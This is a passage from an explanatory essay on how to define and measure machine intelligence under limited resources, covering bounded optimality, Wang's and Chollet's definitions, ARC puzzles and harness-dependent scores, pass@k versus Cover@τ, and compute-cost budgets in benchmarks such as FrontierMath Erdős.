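Approximate methods can still help. In *Defining Intelligence*, a later interview with Edge, Russell described one called rational metareasoning, in which a program does the calculations expected to improve its decision fastest. For example, a game-playing program doesn't work out how to win after a stupid move that its opponent is unlikely to make. Russell said this gave very good results in searching game trees. But he and Subramanian had warned that nothing guarantees such approximations are optimal.

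Bounded optimality ends the regress because it is a standard for the whole program, including its rule for deciding what to think about. The time the rule takes counts like any other computing time. The program doesn't have to prove that its rule is the best one before using it.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian define a bounded-optimal program as follows:

*l*ₒₚₜ = the program *l* in *L*ₘ with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

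*M* is the machine and *L*ₘ is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and *V* is the expected utility of running a given program on *M* in these environments. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so slow decisions lower *V* whenever delay matters. If the program hasn't decided by the end of a time step, the machine may do nothing in that step.

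Their example is a computer with eight megabytes of program memory that plays human grandmasters under tournament rules. Eight megabytes are 2^26 bits, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, which is more than 10^20,000,000. Most don't play legal chess, but because the number is finite, at least one must have the highest expected score.

The standard therefore never requires something that no program can do. Perfect rationality does, because it requires the best action in every situation, even when no program could find it in time. Russell and Subramanian call a way of acting "feasible" on a machine if some program on that machine produces each action at the right moment. A way of acting is computable if a program produces the actions eventually. Feasible thus corresponds to solvable in bounded time, and computable to solvable in principle. Russell told Edge that he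 had wanted a definition of intelligence that would "necessarily have a solution".

Choosing programs instead of actions can also change what counts as rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Players who can reason without limit will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the 99th, and so on back to the first. A program too small to count to 100 can't plan to defect in the last round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that programs with limited memory can reach an equilibrium in which they almost always cooperate.

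### The mail sorter

Since nobody could find the optimal chess program, Russell and Subramanian turned to a simpler problem. An automatic mail sorter reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It can use several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the sorter has to act on the best answer it has so far.

Suppose a fast network takes one second and is right half the time, and a slow one takes six seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A sorter that uses only the fast network answers in time for 90 per cent of letters, so it sorts 45 per cent correctly. With only the slow network, it answers in time for 40 per cent and sorts 36 per cent correctly. If it runs the fast network and then the slow one, 60 per cent of letters get only the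 fast answer and 30 per cent get the slow one, so it sorts 57 per cent correctly.

This advantage depends on the sorter not knowing when the next letter will come. Russell and Subramanian proved that with a known deadline, a sorter can do no better than run the single most accurate network that finishes in time.

In their simulation, the sorter could choose from 40 networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds. They assumed that a one-second network would be right 59 per cent of the time and a five-second network 99 per cent. The sorter could also reject a letter, which took no time and was better than sending it to the wrong bin. The best sequence of networks performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, it did about 7 per cent better than the best single network without using extra computing power. Its lead grew as the letters arrived less regularly.

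The best sequence always runs the networks from fast to slow, which leaves 2^40, or about a trillion, possible sequences. Russell and Subramanian's general method finds the best one in roughly 1.3 million steps, without trying them all. But that sequence is optimal only among sequences of these 40 networks, and someone who trained a better network could beat it.

### Nearly optimal under any deadline

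Even a small change to the machine could make a different program optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in the machine's speed. A program *l* meets this standard on a machine *M* if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every other program *l*′ and every *n* larger than *n*₀,

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**).

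Here, *kM* is the machine running *k* times as fast, and *V*\* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity *n*. Given a faster machine, the program can therefore match any other program's worst results on all sufficiently complex environments. As with Levin's search, this guarantee means little if the constant is huge, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with such a program "unless *k* were enormous".

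They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs set their own running time, weighing a better answer against the delay. Slowing down everything around the program would have the same effect, but they considered that less realistic.

Different deadlines can require different programs. With five seconds for each letter, the sorter in the example should use the fast network, and with eight seconds it should use the slow one. Russell and Subramanian showed how to build a single program that works for any deadline:

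1. Find the best program for a deadline of one second, then for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on.
2. Run these programs one after another.
3. When time runs out, use the best answer so far.

This program needs a machine four times as fast to match one designed for the actual deadline. If the deadline is *t* seconds, the list includes a program designed for at least *t* but less than 2*t* seconds. That program and all the earlier ones together take less than 4*t* seconds, so they finish before the deadline on the faster machine. In the example, the sorter runs the fast network three times and then the slow one. This takes nine seconds on the original machine and 2.25 seconds on the faster one, which is less than the six seconds the slow network needed on the original machine.

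If the programs in the list are only optimal up to a constant factor, the machine has to be faster by that factor as well. In the mail simulation, the combined program on a machine four times as fast outperformed the best sequence for each average arrival rate on the original machine.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop. It can wait for a signal that time is up, or stop when its answer reaches a preset quality, much like Simon's aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian don't cover deadlines that come without warning, where an agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Their example is a researcher who can publish a paper now, or improve it and risk having someone else publish first.

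### Does bounded optimality measure intelligence?

Finding a bounded-optimal program may be impossible in practice. Nobody can test 10^20,000,000 chess programs against grandmasters to find the best one. Russell and Subramanian's definition also ignores how long the designer takes, so a program found after a billion years of searching would count the same as one written in an afternoon.

Russell and Subramanian expected that designers would often use learning to find good programs. For the mail sorter, they proved that if each learned network is probably within 0.02 of the best network that takes equally long, and the estimates of the networks' accuracy are probably within 0.01 of the true values, the resulting program is probably within 0.04 of the best possible score. In the interview with Edge, Russell recommended starting with very restricted machines and environments, where one can solve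 the whole problem.

This is a sensible way to do research, but it doesn't help much with chess. Still, the difficulty of finding the best program isn't a strong objection to the definition, because one can compare two programs on the same machine without knowing the best one.

A more serious problem is that the standard depends on the machine. The best chess program for an old computer is bounded-optimal, even if it would lose every game to the second-best program for a supercomputer, which isn't. Allowing for a constant factor in speed doesn't tell us which of the two is more intelligent. The standard also depends on the environment, so a program can be bounded-optimal for tournament chess without being able to play any other game.

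As a measure of intelligence, the definition also gives absurd results for very simple machines. Suppose a thermostat's memory holds a single bit, so it has only two possible programs. One turns the heating on when the room is cold, and the other turns it on when the room is warm. The first is bounded-optimal, so a thermostat running it meets the standard, while a person who sometimes wastes time on a decision does not. Russell and Subramanian say they are interested in "nontrivial" machines and environments but don't specify how complex a machine has to be.

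Very powerful machines cause the opposite problem, because bounded optimality rules out brute force only when brute force is too slow or uses too much memory. A laptop can check all million seatings for 20 guests in a few seconds. If the host has an hour and gains nothing by finishing early, brute force and her better method are both bounded-optimal, because both always find a correct seating in time if one exists.

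In the interview, Russell defended bounded optimality as a formal definition of intelligence that researchers could work on. He argued that we can ask only how an agent should be set up to do best on average, because it makes no sense to ask which action is rational for an agent that can't calculate the answer. He added that some apparent human mistakes may come from a program that is well designed for the brain's limited hardware.

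Russell also told Edge that an intelligent system shouldn't need an engineer to write a new algorithm for every game. He wanted one general process that decides which calculations are worth doing, whether in chess or backgammon. A designer could encourage this by including many games in the environment. But comparing the thermostat with a person would still require measuring their actual performance on the same tasks, as the budget-based tests do. Bounded optimality is a better standard for how well a program uses its machine than for how intelligent the agent is.

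### Wang's definition: adapting with too little

Pei Wang, whose definition Legg and Hutter criticized, would deny that the thermostat is intelligent at all. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The thermostat follows a fixed rule and can't adapt, however well that rule works.

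Wang's definition requires a system to work under three conditions. The system must be finite, with limited speed and memory. It must work in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose value. It must also be open to tasks and information that its designers didn't foresee.

A system has insufficient knowledge if it doesn't know a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and insufficient resources if it doesn't have enough time to run one. By this standard, the host doesn't need intelligence to seat 200 guests at two tables, because she already has a fast and reliable method. Seating them at three tables may require intelligence, since nobody knows a fast method that always works.

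Wang considers this stricter than Simon's bounded rationality. An agent with limited resources could limit itself to tasks it can already solve, whereas an intelligent system has to handle whatever comes up. He also objects that Russell's approach selects a program from a given set, while Wang's own system, NARS, has to build a new procedure for each case from simple reasoning steps.

This is a fair description of the mail sorter, which chooses from 40 existing networks, but it is less convincing as an objection to bounded optimality in general. NARS is itself one of the programs that a suitable machine can run. If it handles unexpected tasks better than any other program on that machine, it is bounded-optimal in an environment full of such tasks. However, Russell and Subramanian left open how their idea applies to agents that learn as they go.

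Wang excludes evolution because he counts only adaptation that happens within the lifetime of a single system, in response to its own experience. In evolution, changes occur regardless of experience, and selection then preserves some of them. He also says that people don't usually regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. So under his definition, neither evolution nor exhaustive search would count as intelligent, even with unlimited time.

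Legg and Hutter objected that, under Wang's definition, a machine could lose its intelligence by getting a better processor. Wang has a partial answer, because his assumption applies to the system's overall situation and not to every task. A faster computer may solve today's problems easily, but if it is open to any new task, it will keep meeting problems that exceed its resources. This answers the objection for any real computer, but a machine with unlimited knowledge and computing power would still not count as intelligent, which Legg and Hutter would find absurd.

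Wang's definition also doesn't require adaptation to succeed. He defines adaptation as the attempt to use past experience, so it still counts if the future turns out differently and the change makes things worse. He accepts that a system with fixed abilities can do better than an adaptive one in a stable environment. One system can be more intelligent than another if it adapts more efficiently or can acquire more kinds of knowledge, but Wang gives no formula for this and doubts that a fixed set of problems can test it.

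## How do tests of AI systems tell intelligence from brute force?

Wang doubts that a fixed set of problems can test how well a system adapts. The AI researcher François Chollet has a similar worry about any problem that developers know in advance, because they can prepare their system for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he designed a test of unfamiliar puzzles. By his definition, a system is less intelligent if it needs more knowledge or practice to learn a skill, but not if it needs more computing time. Other tests limit the number of attempts or the money spent, and the result can depend heavily on the limit.

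### Two ways to buy a high score

Chollet points out that developers can "buy" skill at a task in two ways. They can build in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls "priors", as the designers of Deep Blue did with chess. They can also add training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of it opening to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

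His simplest example is a table that pairs situations with good actions. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action paired with it. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game, but none of its skill would carry over to another game.

Chollet's measure therefore divides skill by the information a system needed to acquire it. Each task contributes roughly

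skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with valuable tasks weighted more. The last three quantities are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts learning.
- Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning. Repetition adds nothing once the system has absorbed the point, but every repetition that a slow learner needs does count.
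- Generalization difficulty is the share that one would still have to supply, given the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that does best on the training examples.

Suppose the shortest adequate program has 1,000 bits, and two learners each start with 200 of them. The fast learner needs 300 bits of experience, and the slow one needs 800 because it has to see the same things repeatedly. If the generalization difficulty is 0.5 and both reach a skill of 1, the fast learner scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the slow one scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

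The lengths in this formula are Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can calculate the exact score, just as nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests and didn't claim it was the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that acquiring skills efficiently is all we intuitively mean by intelligence, but treats it as one way intelligence shows itself.

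### Computing time is free

Chollet deliberately left out computing time and energy. He thought efficiency with information was the most useful focus for researchers at the time, and suggested that others could add terms for computation, delay, energy or risk. Without such terms, Nora and Omar tie again, because they learn the same things from the same evidence.

An exhaustive search can also score well. Suppose a system generates every possible program, keeps those that fit the training examples, and uses some rule to choose among them. It needs few examples and little built-in knowledge, and the formula doesn't count the 10^34 years the search may take. The rule does matter, because a system that always takes the shortest program that fits succeeds only on tasks with a generalization difficulty of zero, which contribute nothing to its score. A better rule would add to the priors, but the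 formula still wouldn't count the search time.

The formula offers one answer to how to count training and design. Because it adds priors and experience together, it hardly matters which information counts as which. A language model, for example, learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. One can treat the documents as the experience of a blank system or as the priors of the finished model, and either way the relevant information ends up in the denominator.

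The work of producing this information doesn't count, though. If an engineer builds a 200-bit trick into a system, the priors increase by up to 200 bits, whether the engineer took an afternoon or twenty years to discover it. Chollet would credit that work to the engineer. He says that when someone solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

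### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or extend a line until it hits an obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second, with every square correct. The original version allowed three attempts.

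The tasks require only knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist and how to compare small numbers. He kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers couldn't solve them in advance and build the answers into their systems.

Guessing grids at random is hopeless, since a grid of 10 by 10 squares in ten colours has 10^100 possible versions. Searching for the rule is much easier. If a developer writes 100 basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an area, there are 100 million possible sequences of four operations. A computer that tests a million sequences a second would take 100 seconds to test them all, but about 300 years to test every sequence of eight.

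Chollet suggested that a solver might search for programs that reproduce the example pairs, then submit the answers of the three most plausible ones. The winner of the first public ARC competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks. That was far below human performance, but it showed that brute force could solve some of the puzzles.

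Later systems did much better, sometimes at great expense. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC at a high setting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a system that sees the rule from one that tries a vast number of rules. Achille and Soatto's "savant", which has enough computing power to need no insight, would get a perfect score.

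### Counting actions instead of seconds

The third edition of the test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The ARC Prize foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that needs more actions than that is less efficient than a person.

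Chollet's definition requires measuring experience, which an action count does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contrasts this count with cost, which measures the computing used, and the foundation reports both. Its results for Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

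| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When Astra's effort setting went from medium to maximum on the Standard harness, its score rose by 24 points and its cost fell by almost half. If Astra were succeeding by brute force, one would expect the best scores to cost the most. Presumably a model that thinks longer before each move wastes fewer moves.

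With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even successful AI systems would need far more exploration than people. It reports that this is still true of brute-force approaches, but that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out a game.

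Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on a different one, so the gap comes from the harness, not the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

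ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but not the computation between them, so it has the same gap as Legg and Hutter's formula. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run its own code, and it produced maze solvers and search algorithms for particular games. Once such a program has the right map, it can try a million routes without making a move. But the player has to discover the rules first, and ARC-AGI-3 penalizes an agent that uses many actions to find them by blind trial.

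It is also unclear how much the games show about anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied this closely to one kind of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. ARC Prize concedes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

A newer test, *Continual-ARC* (2026), follows Chollet's definition more closely. In 2019, he proposed letting a test-taker ask for new examples of a task until it could reliably solve any of them, and scoring it by how much feedback it had needed. *Continual-ARC* does something similar with a long stream of tasks, each with a feedback budget. The score is the share of the budget the system used, and a failure counts as using all of it. Unlike a single episode, the stream can also show whether a system has learned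 a rule or only memorized an answer.

### What happens after a thousand attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. Researchers often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

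This makes random guessing look impressive. A guesser has a 25 per cent chance of answering a four-option question correctly on the first attempt, and a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that ignores the question and guesses at random from that range has a 64 per cent chance of hitting the answer within 1,024 attempts.

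To estimate pass@*k*, researchers collect *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* would include at least one correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of those contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53 per cent.

As *k* grows, pass@*k* shifts from measuring what a model does in bounded time to measuring what it could do in principle, because any problem the model has any chance of solving eventually counts as solved.

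### Does training add abilities or save attempts?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used large values of *k* to study how language models learn to reason. In one common kind of training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training program adjusts it to make successful answers more likely. Yue and colleagues compared several sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model before and after this training, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

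The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was ahead by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. In another comparison, the trained model led by almost 30 points with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

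Suppose, for example, that the untrained model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises the chance to 90 per cent on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. On the hard contest problems of AIME 2024, the untrained model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised the score at every *k*.

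Whether the trained models are more intelligent therefore depends on the budget. Someone who can afford only one attempt should prefer the trained model, but someone with a reliable checker and money for 1,000 attempts may prefer the untrained one.

### Removing the lucky guesses

Yue and colleagues recognized that with an astronomically large *k*, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct argument. They replied that their models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. But on AIME problems, a blind guesser would also do well with 1,024 attempts.

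To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind some of them, choosing from the hardest problems, which a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. In a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model had solved 25 such questions, and it gave at least one sound argument for 24 of them. On AIME, it did so for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case. The programming results support the same conclusion, since a program has to pass a series of tests and guessing hardly helps. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the entire result, although the researchers read the arguments for only a small number of problems.

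*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are right, but only 2 of those have sound reasoning. The ordinary pass@10 is 67 per cent, and the stricter version is 19 per cent. The stricter version requires a person or program to judge every argument.

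In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) instead measure reliability with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's attempts succeed. In the example above, at τ = 0.2, the untrained model covers none of the ten problems because it is right only 10 per cent of the time, while the trained model covers six.

One test used probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. An untrained model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. A blind guesser choosing among the 30 values would solve 99 per cent of them within 128 attempts, but would cover none at τ = 0.2, where a problem counts as covered only if at least 20 per cent of attempts are correct. On harder versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, the untrained model covered 15 per cent at τ = 0.2 and only 1 per cent at τ = 0.8, while the best trained model covered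 34 per cent and 23 per cent respectively.

The ranking of training methods also changed with the threshold. GRPO was ahead of GSPO at τ = 0.2 (22.7 versus 20.3 per cent) but behind it at τ = 0.8 (12.0 versus 15.4 per cent).

Dragoi and colleagues proved that pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The weights are equal at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 128 half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.54 per cent, so the score mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds. The two measures can therefore favour different models without either being wrong.

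Cover@τ still needs a sensible threshold. On questions with four options, a blind guesser is right 25 per cent of the time and would cover every problem at τ = 0.2. A high threshold gives no credit for rare successes, which is too strict when a checker can identify them. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the simpler compromise of keeping *k* between 2 and 32. That works for problems with many possible answers, but ten attempts are too many when there are only four options.

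### Three hundred dollars per problem

A checker that examines the whole argument removes the problem of lucky guesses. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so a guesser would have to get the whole proof right.

The research institute Epoch AI used Lean to build a test from 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

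Of the five models in the first run, only Astra solved anything. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours, a score of 2 out of 68. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and counted every problem that Astra solved at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
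| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time. All the successes on the other three problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the original rules. Astra's score is therefore 2 out of 68 under the original rules and 5 out of 68 with a larger budget.

The table also makes the extra solutions look cheaper than they were. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional problems cost more than $65,000 each. Most of this money went on failed attempts, which should be counted because nobody could have known beforehand which problems to skip.

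The budget also has to cover writing the proof in Lean, as well as finding the mathematical idea behind it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős conjecture, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code because it had to develop a theory that Lean's library lacked. A model might therefore find the key idea for $50 and still fail the test because writing the proof in Lean would exceed the budget.

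Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or machines by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. They show that current methods can solve these problems. But Epoch AI had complained in September that companies disclose little about the computing behind such results, and without that information one can't tell how the model would do with $300.

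### Cheaper chips or better programs?

A budget in dollars also buys more computing as prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues collected the costs of running language models on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

They then separated three causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster for all models than for open-weight ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. Hardware for a given amount of computing gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest to better algorithms. The factors multiply to give the total:

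| Test | Yearly fall in price | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The estimates are rough. For algorithms, the 90 per cent range runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on the science questions and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. The estimates also cover only the models that offered the best value at release. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, they found no clear improvement from algorithms on the science questions.

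The Erdős test shows why the cause of a price drop matters. If prices fell by 30 per cent just because chips got cheaper, Astra's $405 solution to problem 1 would cost about $284 and its $363 solution to problem 548 about $254. Both would fit within the $300 budget, and Astra's score could rise from 2 to 4 without any change in the program. If the limit were set in computing steps instead, cheaper chips would not affect the score. The score would rise only if the program needed fewer steps, which is better evidence of intelligence.

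At the same time, the best results have become more expensive. The cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test. This cost can rise even though prices are falling. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the total cost rises tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues also measured progress with the budget held fixed. On the science questions, models improved only about half as fast as they appeared to when cost was ignored, and scores below a given price had levelled off. Fixing the budget made much less difference on AIME and on a test of software repair. In one comparison on AIME, a run costing 10 cents matched the performance of one that had cost a dollar three months earlier. Greater spending therefore explains a good deal of the progress on the science questions and rather little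 on the other two tests, although the software data are too sparse to support a strong conclusion.

### Paying once or paying every time

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that AIME and software repair benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model. If so, developers moved some of the expense from testing to training. Yue and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models trained with reinforcement learning found answers on the first attempt that models without this training found only after many attempts.

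Suppose an untrained model needs 100 attempts at 10 cents each to solve a typical problem, and a checker picks out the right answer for free. Training the model for $1 million cuts this to one attempt. Each problem then costs 10 cents instead of $10, so the training pays for itself after about 101,000 problems. A laboratory with 1,000 problems would spend $10,000 on repeated attempts and over $1 million on the trained model.

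A test that counts only running costs will always favour the trained model. In the extreme case, it favours Block's lookup table, which answers at once because someone did all the work beforehand. Counting the whole cost of training against a single test would be just as misleading, since the same model may answer billions of other questions. It makes sense for a buyer to divide the training cost by the number of problems the model will solve. Chollet's count of priors and experience is more informative for someone who wants to know how well a system learns, because a system trained on very similar problems has less left to learn.

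Comparisons with people raise the same difficulty. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It estimated that the electricity to power a brain during one attempt would cost 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less. Neither figure includes the player's upbringing and education or the evolution of the brain. Astra's $26,098 likewise covers running the model on the test but not building it.
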